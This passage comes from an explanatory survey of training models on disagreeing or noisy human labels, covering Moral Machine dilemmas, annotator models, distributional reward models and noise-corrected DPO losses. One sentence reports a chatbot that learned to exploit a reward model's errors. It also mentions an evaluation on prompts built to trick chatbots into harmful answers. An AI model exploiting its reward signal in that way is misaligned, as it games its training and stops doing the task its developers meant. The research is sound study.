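| Share of workers | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.764 |
| Each label as a separate entry | 0.598 | 0.570 | 0.728 | 0.763 |
| Counts, with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 0.595 | 0.570 | 0.729 | 0.760 |

Every method that used all the labels had a slightly lower loss than training on majority labels. The methods in the second and third rows have mathematically equivalent losses because every pair had the same number of labels, yet BERT's results for them differ by 0.004, so differences of that size are evidently due to chance. On the separate test set, RoBERTa with the special layer reached a loss of 0.566 and a macro-F1 of 0.783, against 0.577 and 0.746 with majority labels.

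Before scoring, Lourie and colleagues rescaled each model's outputs by a single number chosen to make its probabilities fit the development data. This corrects some of the overconfidence that majority labels cause, so the gap between models trained on majority labels and models trained on every label was probably larger before rescaling.

Using every label can also hurt performance when labels are spread unevenly across items. Readers of the full stories chose among five verdicts, and some stories received thousands more labels than others. Treating each label as a separate training example let the popular stories dominate, and RoBERTa's loss was 1.045, slightly worse than the 1.043 it reached with majority labels. Giving each story equal weight and training on the share of labels each verdict received lowered the loss to 1.027.

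### Separating disagreement from the model's own doubt

An ordinary model that gives an answer a probability of 0.5 may be certain that people split evenly. It may also have no idea which way they lean, though they all agree. Lourie and colleagues designed the Dirichlet-multinomial layer to tell these cases apart:

1. For each possible answer j, the network produces a number zⱼ, as usual.
2. The layer turns it into a positive number, αⱼ = e^zⱼ. An ordinary layer would instead divide each e^zⱼ by their sum to get a probability.
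3. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible split of opinion. The expected share for answer j is αⱼ divided by the sum of the α values, exactly the probability an ordinary layer would give. The larger the sum, the more certain the model is about the split.
4. Training maximises the probability of the counts that the workers actually produced, averaged over all the splits the model considers possible.

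With two answers, N workers, and counts y₁ and y₂, that probability is

[N! / (y₁! y₂!)] × [Γ(α₁ + α₂) / Γ(N + α₁ + α₂)] × [Γ(y₁ + α₁) / Γ(α₁)] × [Γ(y₂ + α₂) / Γ(α₂)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The loss is its negative logarithm. In the following examples the expected share is always one half, and five workers answer.

| α₁, α₂ | What the model predicts | Chance of 5 to 0 for the first answer | Chance of 3 to 2 for the first answer |
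|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | People split about evenly | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1 | Any split is equally likely | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | People mostly agree, but on an unknown answer | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The third prediction has the lowest loss if all five workers agree, and the first has the lowest loss if they split three to two. The model can therefore learn which questions divide people even when it can't predict which side will win, but it needs several labels on the same pair. With only one label per pair, the formula reduces to α₁/(α₁ + α₂), so all three rows would have the same loss.

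In these experiments the layer did no better than training on plain shares. Its benefit is the extra information in its output, which could help a developer decide whether to collect more data or treat a question as contested.

### The best possible score when people disagree

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the best possible performance of a hypothetical model given the exact share of people who would choose each answer, but no information about which workers were asked.

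The true shares are unknown, so the researchers assumed that shares across the dataset follow a Dirichlet distribution and fitted it to all the counts. They then updated it with each pair's votes. For example, if every split were equally likely at first, a unanimous vote of five would raise the expected share to 6/7, not to 1. They averaged the perfect predictor's loss over all the shares that remained plausible. In simulations where they knew the true loss, the estimate was off by about 1% at most, even with three annotators per item.

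For the pairs of actions, the estimated best possible scores on the test set were a loss of 0.498 and a macro-F1 of 0.846. Training on all the labels lowered RoBERTa's loss from 0.577 to 0.566, about a seventh of the distance to the estimated limit. The remaining gap presumably reflects how well the model understood the text. The limit counts workers' mistakes as disagreement, and it doesn't apply to a model that knows who is answering.

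### Models of annotators and of clusters

People disagree more about some moral questions than about related factual ones. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 dilemmas. Any two annotators chose the same action about two thirds of the time, and their agreement was 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). When they judged what would benefit the person described, agreement was 0.92. The researchers settled the disagreements by majority vote.

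Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, instead trained a model to predict each annotator's answer. They used 35,108 tweets, each labelled by three to eight of 23 trained annotators. For each of five themes, such as care or authority, the annotator marked a tweet as expressing the virtue, the vice or neither, so the labels are moral judgements but not comparisons. BERT converts each tweet into numbers that are the same for every annotator, and a final layer with separate weights for each annotator uses them to predict that person's answer.

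Macro-F1 on individual answers, out of 100, rose from 62.6 with no information about the annotator to 72.8 with this layer. The gain was largest for purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0), where the annotators agreed less than they did on care and fairness.

A much simpler layer, with three numbers per annotator and theme, reached 66.8. Replacing those numbers with a record of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. So this part of the gain may come largely from differences in how readily annotators call a tweet moral, rather than differences in their moral views. Some groups of annotators also had no tweets in common, so part of what looks like personal perspective could come from the subject matter each group saw.

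The larger layer did substantially worse at predicting aggregated labels when Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators. The researchers attribute this to having the model predict how annotators would judge kinds of tweets they had never labelled. Letting per-person models vote carries the same risk if each person answered questions about only part of the domain.

Grouping annotators gives each model more data than training a separate model for each annotator. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of annotators agreed, grouped those who agreed most, usually into three clusters, and took the majority label within each cluster. Their 40 datasets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, which are subjective judgements but mostly not ethical ones. On an English emotion dataset with 82 annotators, a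 vote among the cluster models scored 60.4, compared with 46.9 for a vote among models of individual annotators. The cluster vote scored higher in 11 of the 15 datasets where the researchers made this comparison.

They also report large gains over training on majority labels when one network predicted all the clusters' labels. Average macro-F1 rose from 42.7 to 54.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech. These scores measure agreement with the overall majority label, so keeping disagreement in the training labels seems to help even when the goal is to predict the majority.

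But some of the majority-label models had barely learned anything. On isiZulu hate speech, the majority-label model scored 21.0 and the cluster model 89.7. About half of those posts are neutral, so a model that called every post neutral would score about 23. The averages therefore partly measure failed training runs, which better settings might have prevented.

*Learning from Personal Preferences* (Jiang, Ustun and Hullman, 2024) proposes a related method that trains several models, each specialised for a different part of the population. The paper suggests judging such systems by how well they serve people throughout the population, which a score against the majority label can't measure.

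### Language-model preferences: shares against majority labels

The remaining methods come from work on chatbots, where annotators compare two responses. Their labels reflect style, accuracy and helpfulness as well as ethics, so the results may not apply to moral dilemmas.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on vote shares and on majority labels, then tested them on two public benchmarks (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*). RewardBench consists largely of pairs where one response is clearly better, while PPE-P measures agreement with human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The table shows the results for a model with three billion parameters.

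| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy (%) | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Shares | 71.7 | 0.209 | 59.3 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9 | 0.194 | 57.1 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Shares | 79.4 | 0.169 | 60.9 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7 | 0.178 | 60.3 | 0.285 |

Training on majority labels worked clearly better in one of four cases, on the benchmark with clearer answers. In the other three, it produced worse probabilities. The choice of labels also mattered when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot and scored the results with a stronger reward model. The chatbot trained on the majority-label model's scores soon got worse, because it learned to exploit that model's errors.

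### A distribution of utilities for each option

A pooled model trained on shares can represent a divided population only by putting two utilities close together. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a whole distribution of utilities for each option. In one version, option A has a mean utility μ(A) and a standard deviation s(A), and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

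If every option had the same standard deviation, this would be the Thurstone-Mosteller model. A second version gives each option a probability for each of several fixed utility values. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which A's value is higher than B's, counting ties as half.

The extra number helps with options that people love or hate. In the earlier example with 100 people, sixty ranked A first and forty ranked it last, while everyone preferred B to C. The Bradley-Terry model could not fit these preferences. A distributional model can come very close:

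| Option | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Cautious score (1st percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 20 | −40.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

These values predict that 59% prefer A to B, 61% prefer A to C and almost everyone prefers B to C, which is close to the true figures of 60%, 60% and 100%. But the developers still have to decide how to rank the options. Ranking by the means puts A first, while a cautious rule based on the worst 1% of each distribution puts B first.

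Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which instruction applied to each pair. They measured r², the share of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between the options' means. A low r² indicates that something missing from the input is affecting the answers. For the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two together. The method therefore detected the conflict from the comparisons alone, but the conflict was between two labelling instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method can detect differences in people's values.

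They also checked how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed utility values did worse when it ranked responses by their mean utility (32.1%) but better when it ranked them by the worst 1% (13.4%). Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with both rankings, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

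The predicted spread has no natural unit. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a standard deviation of 20 doesn't represent a fixed amount of disagreement. The doubling does not affect r² or the cautious ranking, because the means and standard deviations grow by the same factor.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. On the HelpSteer3 data, this raised the RewardBench accuracy of the model with means and standard deviations from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%. The extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from information already in those systems.

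### Ensembles that divide as people do

Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues give each model a weight. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options, the total weight of the models preferring one option equals the share of people who prefer it. In the 100-person example, two models are enough. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the options A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A.

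Small ensembles can come close to calibration even in large populations, for the same reason that small opinion polls work. The rankings of k randomly chosen people reproduce any share with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so some group of 25 people has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. However, the builder doesn't have people's complete rankings, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. They therefore train the models one at a time. The first model fits the observed shares, each later one fits the remaining errors, and the builder readjusts the weights after each addition.

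The experiments used four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 labels per pair, although the votes in one dataset came from AI models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models usually had a lower squared error than the best possible single model that only picks a winner for each pair. When the votes split 6 to 4, such a model is off by at least 0.4, which gives a squared error of at least 0.16.

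That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model can predict exactly 60% for that pair, and the researchers did not include one in the comparison. The ensemble adds a set of complete rankings, each of which can train its own chatbot. A developer could then choose a chatbot at random according to the weights, let users pick one, or show several answers. Halpern and colleagues also prove that dropping models that disagree sharply with most people worsens calibration by only a limited amount.

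The models in the ensemble don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If half the population ranks three options A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, even though half of this second population puts B first and nobody in the first does. Because the pairwise shares are the same in both cases, identifying the real groups requires knowing which answers came from the same person, or asking people to rank more than two options at a time.

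### When majority labels are enough

Majority labels are simple to store, work with any classifier and remove many labeling mistakes. If a question has one right answer and each of five people independently gets it right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model trained on all the labels would also rank the right answer first, since 80% is more than half, but it would need enough data to average out the mistakes.

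A single label per item also gives an evaluation a clear target. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and AI ethical judgements, uses the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point", not as moral truth, and leaves out items with no usable majority. This is reasonable for measuring agreement with common opinion, but the score excludes some of the questions on which people disagree most.

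*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about when majority labels work well. It compared models trained on majority labels with models trained on label distributions on four tasks: detecting hate speech, abusive language, irony and a text's stance on a controversial topic. The majority-label model had the higher macro-F1 in only one of eight comparisons, by 61.2 to 49.0, on the abusive-language data, where annotators agreed most. The models trained on distributions matched the spread of human answers better in all eight. As in the cluster study, though, some of the majority-label models were weak. On hate speech, one model's scores match those of a model that never predicts hate speech.

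*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an overview of social choice in AI, notes that builders can also weight annotators' votes by their estimated reliability. On an ethical question, this works only if builders can tell an unreliable annotator from one who disagrees.

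## Can a trained model be more accurate than the labels it learned from?

A trained model can be more accurate than its labels if the mistakes in them are scattered and there are enough labels to average them out. For example, everyone might stand by the same answer to a dilemma on reflection, but one label in five is a slip. A model trained on enough of these labels gives the right answer the higher probability, so choosing the more probable answer is right every time. The model still matches only 80% of new labels, because one in five of those is also a slip.

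*Transcendence* (2024) simulates this effect with five experts who each apply their own noisy version of the true rule. Each of 10,000 examples gets its label from one expert chosen at random. A model trained on these labels outperforms the experts if they differ enough from one another and the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compares the effect to the wisdom of crowds and notes that it requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

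In the clearest case with ethical comparisons, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, 2019) trained a small neural network on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They then used the network's predictions, instead of the raw answers, to find faults in a simpler model.

### Why the network can be a better yardstick than the data

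Researchers often improve a model by studying its largest errors. If a model predicts that 20% of people will choose an outcome and 70% do, it may lack a feature that matters to people. But the 70% may also be due to chance. Scientific Regret Minimization is meant to avoid adding features to explain chance results. Researchers fit a flexible network and a simple model to the same answers, find the dilemmas where their predictions differ most, and add features to the simple model that would explain the difference. They repeat this until the two models' predictions are close.

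Write f for the true share of people who would choose an outcome, g for the simple model's prediction, and y for the observed share. If y = f + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the dilemma, the average squared gap between the data and the simple model is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The gap contains the noise variance, which no improvement to the simple model can remove. Now replace the data with the network's prediction, f̂. Since f̂ − g = (f − g) + (f̂ − f),

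E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

The noise variance has gone, but the network's own error has come in. Agrawal and colleagues therefore prefer the network as a yardstick when

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ².

For example, suppose the simple model is typically off by 5 percentage points, the data by 10 and the network by 3, and these errors are unrelated. The average squared gap between the simple model and the data is then 25 + 100 = 125, and only a fifth of that comes from the simple model's error. The average squared gap between the simple model and the network is 25 + 9 = 34, and about three quarters of that comes from the simple model's error.

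The inequality is not quite enough on its own, because it would also hold if the network made exactly the same mistakes as the simple model. The left-hand side would then be −E[(f − g)²], but the two models would never disagree, so we would learn nothing by comparing them. The argument works best when the two models' errors are unrelated. The middle term is then zero, and the inequality holds if the network's squared error is below the noise variance.

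Agrawal and colleagues checked the argument on simulated data from a known curve with added noise. Once the network's error fell below the noise, its disagreements with a simple model tracked that model's true errors better than the raw data did. The true curve is unknown for real answers, so as a rough substitute they trusted the network once it predicted new answers better than the simple model. In a preliminary study of 12.5 million decisions, they found that the network needed more than about 100,000 labels to do so.

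Looking only at the largest raw errors is also more misleading in a larger dataset. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest fluke is typically about 2.7 standard deviations among 100 dilemmas and about five among a million.

### The dog, the three cats and 649 answers

The simple model gives every type of character a utility and adds up the utilities on each side. It also penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues call this the hybrid model because it combines the value of the outcome with rules about how it comes about.

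Its largest error against the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car can either stay on course and kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, or swerve and kill a dog and three cats. In 99.4% of the 649 answers, the respondent sacrificed the four people. The hybrid model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%.

The researchers found 44 other dilemmas with the same types of people in the car's path, an equal number of dogs or cats on the other side, no crossing signal and at least 50 answers. In each, between 11.3% and 25.5% of the answers were to sacrifice the people.

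The odd result probably came from a recording fault, or from one person or program answering repeatedly, though Agrawal and colleagues do not identify a cause. If the true share were 16.8%, the share among 649 independent answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The recorded share is more than 50 standard deviations away, too far for ordinary slips to explain. A majority vote on this dilemma would have kept the wrong label. The network was barely affected because these answers make up about 0.004% of the dataset, and the network's roughly 3,000 parameters also had to fit millions of other answers.

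Other records also look suspicious. In one dilemma, none of 1,124 answers sacrificed the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44.2% would. But the network may not always be right. In a dilemma between old and young pedestrians, 52.3% of 5,758 answers sacrificed the left side, while the network predicted 40.3%. With so many answers, chance alone would move the share by less than one point, so either these records are faulty too or the network has smoothed away a real difference.

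Across all dilemmas, the network's predictions closely matched the observed shares on average. A straight line fitted to the two had a slope of 1.003, where 1 would be a perfect match, and passed almost exactly through zero. The network was therefore not generally overconfident, but it could still have made large errors on particular dilemmas.

### Turning disagreements into features

The hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one such dilemma from the preliminary study, the car is heading for a pregnant woman and can swerve into a cat. The simple model predicted that 41.1% of answers would favor saving the woman, and the network predicted 79.7%. The actual share was 77.9%. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and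 a cat.

Agrawal and colleagues added a feature that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals. The largest error against the raw data would have suggested the opposite, because it came from the dilemma with the dog and three cats. They then added contrasts such as old against young, then finer ones such as doctors against other people, then combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's path.

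| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0 |
| Utilitarian: character utilities only | 71.9 |
| Hybrid: utilities and penalties | 75.6 |
| Hybrid with six contrasts between groups | 76.0 |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4 |
| With three-way combinations (final model) | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Table lookup | 80.4 |

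The final model matches the network, and a person can read off the weight of every feature. Its gain of 1.2 points over the hybrid model is small on average, but it includes dilemmas where the hybrid model predicted the wrong majority. An automatic search did worse, never getting above 75.9%. It started with all the hybrid model's features and their two-way and three-way combinations, then repeatedly dropped the ones that didn't matter. These combinations can't express whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, because that depends on all the characters at once.

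### What the 80.4% ceiling measures

The table lookup records the share of people who chose each outcome in each dilemma and predicts the more common one. The researchers measured its accuracy on the same answers they used to build it, but they tested all the other models on dilemmas kept out of training. The lookup's score may therefore not be the upper limit for the other models.

This inflates the lookup's accuracy, especially where a dilemma has few answers. If one person answered, the lookup is always right. If three people answered by flipping coins, it is right 75% of the time on average, although nobody could predict new flips with more than 50% accuracy. It also scores 99.4% on the faulty record with the dog and cats. The highest accuracy possible for a model that sees only the dilemma must therefore be below 80.4%, and the network may be closer to that limit than it appears in the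 table.

A model given each respondent's identity could exceed even the inflated figure, because it can make different predictions for different people. Binz and colleagues saw a similar effect with Centaur, the language model trained on psychological experiments. In two experiments on gambles and delayed rewards, it substantially exceeded the estimated ceiling because it could use context such as a participant's earlier choices. When it predicted each choice separately, it reached only about half of that ceiling.

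### Three experiments with new participants

Features found by searching a dataset may fit only that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore wrote down predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 28 dilemmas. Five of these were attention checks that offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once.

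- Criminals: people should save a criminal from the car less often than another person when the alternative is a dog.
- Children: when a child is crossing illegally, adding an adult to both sides should make people less willing to save the child's side. The same addition should make no difference if the child is crossing legally or there is no signal.
- Missing signals: without a crossing signal, people should treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. They should treat a woman or an athlete as halfway between legal and illegal.

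| Experiment | Predicted differences found | Predicted absences of a difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 18 of 18 | – |
| Children | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Missing signals | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In total, 36 of 38 predictions held. The result for criminals is the most convincing, because people saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. This experiment also gives some independent support to the network's output for the odd dilemma. With no signal and the car heading for an ordinary man, 15% of participants sacrificed him to save the dog.

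The result for children is less clear. In the Moral Machine data, 64% saved a boy crossing illegally in the car's path rather than an old man, but only 52% did so when there was also an adult on each side. The supplementary results of the new experiment show the reverse, with 64% saving the boy without the adults and 71% with them. The other three comparisons with an illegal crossing are also reversed. The paper's text describes the effect as confirmed, so the column headings may be swapped. If the headings are correct, three of the 36 successes are differences in the wrong direction. Another 11 of the successes are predictions of no difference, which are easier to satisfy because a small effect can go undetected.

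### What smoothing cannot fix

Smoothing works only while the model cannot fit every label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a network that at first fits only the correctly labelled examples. With further training it memorises the wrong labels too, and its predictions on new examples get worse. Stopping training early can prevent this. Other methods try to identify the wrong labels or estimate how often they occur. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (Si, Cui and colleagues, 2025) finds that wrong labels mainly disturb the less important components of a network's weights, as long as the labels are not too inaccurate.

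All of this assumes that each example has a correct label. If ten people in 100 choose a different answer from the rest, a pooled model makes the same prediction whether they made a mistake or sincerely disagreed. Taking the more probable answer can therefore overrule sincere disagreement as well as correct mistakes.

The Moral Machine network also predicts the same split in every country, because its inputs describe only the dilemma. Awad and colleagues, however, found three major clusters of countries with different preferences. If one community answered a dilemma differently from everyone else, the comparison with similar dilemmas would make its answers look like errors. Such a difference is unlikely to explain the 649 answers, since hardly any group would sacrifice four people for pets so consistently in one dilemma and not in the others. It would be much harder to rule out for a subtler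 question. Cousins and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a separate model to each person, because moral judgements vary so much.

A model also learns the errors that most of its labels share. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on aggregate preferences inherits cultural biases. The labels also depend on who is asked. When a criminal was crossing legally in the car's path, 50% of Moral Machine answers favored saving the criminal over the dog, compared with 65% of Mechanical Turk participants. More Moral Machine answers would increase the network's confidence in the 50% figure.

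The format of the question can have a similar effect. *How morally egalitarian are we?*, an article in the science magazine Cosmos, covers a challenge to the Moral Machine results by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, who argued that people prefer equal treatment when they can choose it. The Moral Machine team replied that the two parts of Bigman and Gray's experiment framed the question differently. The team also released data from sliders that let visitors adjust their preferences after 13 decisions, and the slider settings still favoured unequal treatment. But the sliders started at positions based on each visitor's earlier choices, so they were not a fully independent check. If forced choices do distort people's answers, a network trained on those answers will reproduce the distortion.

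### Later uses

Researchers have since used the approach mostly outside ethics. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2024) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. They modified a network trained on these decisions into an interpretable model that predicts almost as well. The results suggest that people's ability to respond well and to reason about the other player depends on the game's complexity.

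Few studies can collect that many answers, so Binz and colleagues used Centaur as the benchmark for a study with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. In the simple model, people count positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. In every choice that Centaur predicted correctly and this model missed, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the model's score from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5, on a measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better.

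Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the revision as well in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They gave a language model the simple model's code and the choices that the simple model had predicted much worse than Centaur, and the language model rewrote the code. After five rounds, the average score was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. These scores may be somewhat optimistic because the procedure revised and scored the models on the same participants' choices.

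Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, conclude that a model like Centaur gives a trustworthy estimate of how predictable people are only for the kinds of experiment it was trained on. They tested smaller models trained on the same data. Hiding the content of the tasks and feedback removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so they were clearly using it. This is evidence against critics' claim that Centaur relies on patterns in people's past choices and largely ignores the task. On the kinds of experiment in the training data, eight models of very different sizes had average losses within 0.028 of one another. On 18 new experiments, the spread was 0.244, and the largest models did best. By that standard, researchers would have to validate Centaur on ethical comparisons before using it to decide which ethical labels are noise.

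## How can wrong labels be found and corrected during training?

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can adjust the loss so that the errors cancel out on average, even without knowing which labels are wrong. They can also estimate how reliable each annotator or label is, then give doubtful labels less weight or reverse them. These methods correct errors more directly than relying on a large network to smooth over scattered mistakes, but they need stronger assumptions about how the mistakes arise.

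In the simplest noise model, each recorded label is the opposite of the person's real judgement with a fixed chance e, regardless of who is answering and what the question is. Someone who clicks at random on one question in five fits this model with e = 0.1, because half of the random clicks happen to be right. If a share p of people really prefer A, the share of labels for A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

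Solving for p gives p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e). If 70% of the labels are for A and e = 0.1, the true share is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

Flips of this kind move every percentage closer to 50%, but never past it as long as e is below one half. They also don't change the Borda ranking, because each option's average win rate changes by the same formula. In the earlier example with 100 people, the win rates of A, B and C were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. With e = 0.1 they become 0.58, 0.66 and 0.26, which keeps the same order. A developer who has plenty of labels for every pair and only wants a ranking can therefore ignore this noise. It matters more when labels are scarce, or when the size of the utility gaps affects later training.

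### A loss that cancels the flips on average

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a corrected loss for this noise model and applies it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparison labels without a separate reward model. It defines a response's utility as the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before training.

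Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the label is A, and L(B) the loss when it is B. We want corrected losses C(A) and C(B) that equal the ordinary loss on the true label when averaged over possible flips:

(1 − e) C(A) + e C(B) = L(A)

(1 − e) C(B) + e C(A) = L(B)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in C(B) cancel, and since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e,

C(A) = [(1 − e) L(A) − e L(B)] / (1 − 2e).

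The corrected loss is unbiased because it solves the two equations. For example, suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and e = 0.1. The ordinary losses are 0.22 for a label A and 1.61 for a label B, and the corrected losses are 0.05 and 1.78. If the true answer is A, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a label A.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign, and no division: (1 − e) L(A) + e L(B). The sign makes a large difference to the model's predictions. If 70% of the labels are for A and e = 0.1, the losses have their minimum at these values:

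| Loss | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing | 0.66 |
| Corrected | 0.75 |

Smoothing moves the prediction away from the true 75%. It can still help prevent overconfidence when each pair has only one label, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels.

Compared with the ordinary loss, the corrected loss pushes the model harder towards every recorded label, by a constant e / (1 − 2e). When each pair has many labels, the extra pushes from right and wrong labels largely cancel. But with only one label per pair, a flexible model can lower the loss without limit by becoming more and more confident in that label, even if it is wrong.

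Another option is to keep the usual logarithm but apply it to the chance of *recording* the label, flips included:

−ln[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)],

where p is now the model's probability for the recorded answer. This noise-aware loss also leads to a prediction of 0.75 in the example, and no single label can cost more than −ln e, or 2.3 when e = 0.1. Several of the newer methods build on it.

Even a perfect correction does not restore the information lost to wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error that grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. To keep the bound the same as with no wrong labels, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong and 6.25 times as many when 30% are. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows e, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

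### How noisy are preference data?

Pairs with an obvious answer make it easier to estimate the error rate, e. If nobody would sincerely choose B, the share of labels for B is a direct estimate of e. On other pairs, that share alone isn't enough, because mistakes and sincere disagreement can produce the same split.

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate, which it credits mainly to Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), that 20% to 40% of the pairs in preference datasets are noisy. It also cites a finding from the same 2024 work that a ten-percentage-point increase in noise can reduce a model's win rate by thirty points. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a smaller effect. In its experiments, reversing 10% of the labels at random reduced the win rate of ordinary DPO by about four points,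 and reversing 30% reduced it by about fifteen.

Other figures measure disagreement between annotators, not their error rates. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) reports that annotators disagree on 39% of the examples in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two collections of chatbot comparisons. Common causes include long-winded responses, vague requests and refusals on safety grounds. If five annotators all had the same opinion and each chose the wrong label by mistake one time in ten, 41% of pairs would still have at least one dissenting label. Annotators who made no mistakes but had different opinions could disagree just as often. All of these estimates come from chatbot data, so we can learn little from them about how often people make mistakes when choosing between two kidney patients.

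### Estimating the reliability of each annotator

A single value of e does not distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. In the 1970s, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model for estimating each annotator's error rates without any known correct answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model assumes every item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make mistakes independently. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. Majority voting, by contrast, implicitly treats all annotators as equally reliable.

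With two options, the confusion matrix contains two error rates: the chance of answering B when the truth is A, and the reverse. If it is arbitrary which option comes first, there is usually no reason for the rates to differ, so one flip rate per annotator is enough. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, use this simplification. They combine it with a model that predicts the true preference from the features of the two options, and fit everything together by expectation-maximisation:

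1. Start with random feature weights and a random flip rate for each annotator.
2. Expectation step: for each pair, calculate the probability that the true preference is A. Multiply the feature model's probability of A by (1 − r) for every annotator who chose A and by r for every annotator who chose B, where r is that annotator's flip rate. Do the same for B, then rescale the two results so that they add up to one.
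3. Maximisation step: refit the feature weights, counting each pair as partly A and partly B according to these probabilities. Set each annotator's flip rate to the average probability that their labels were wrong.
4. Repeat the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

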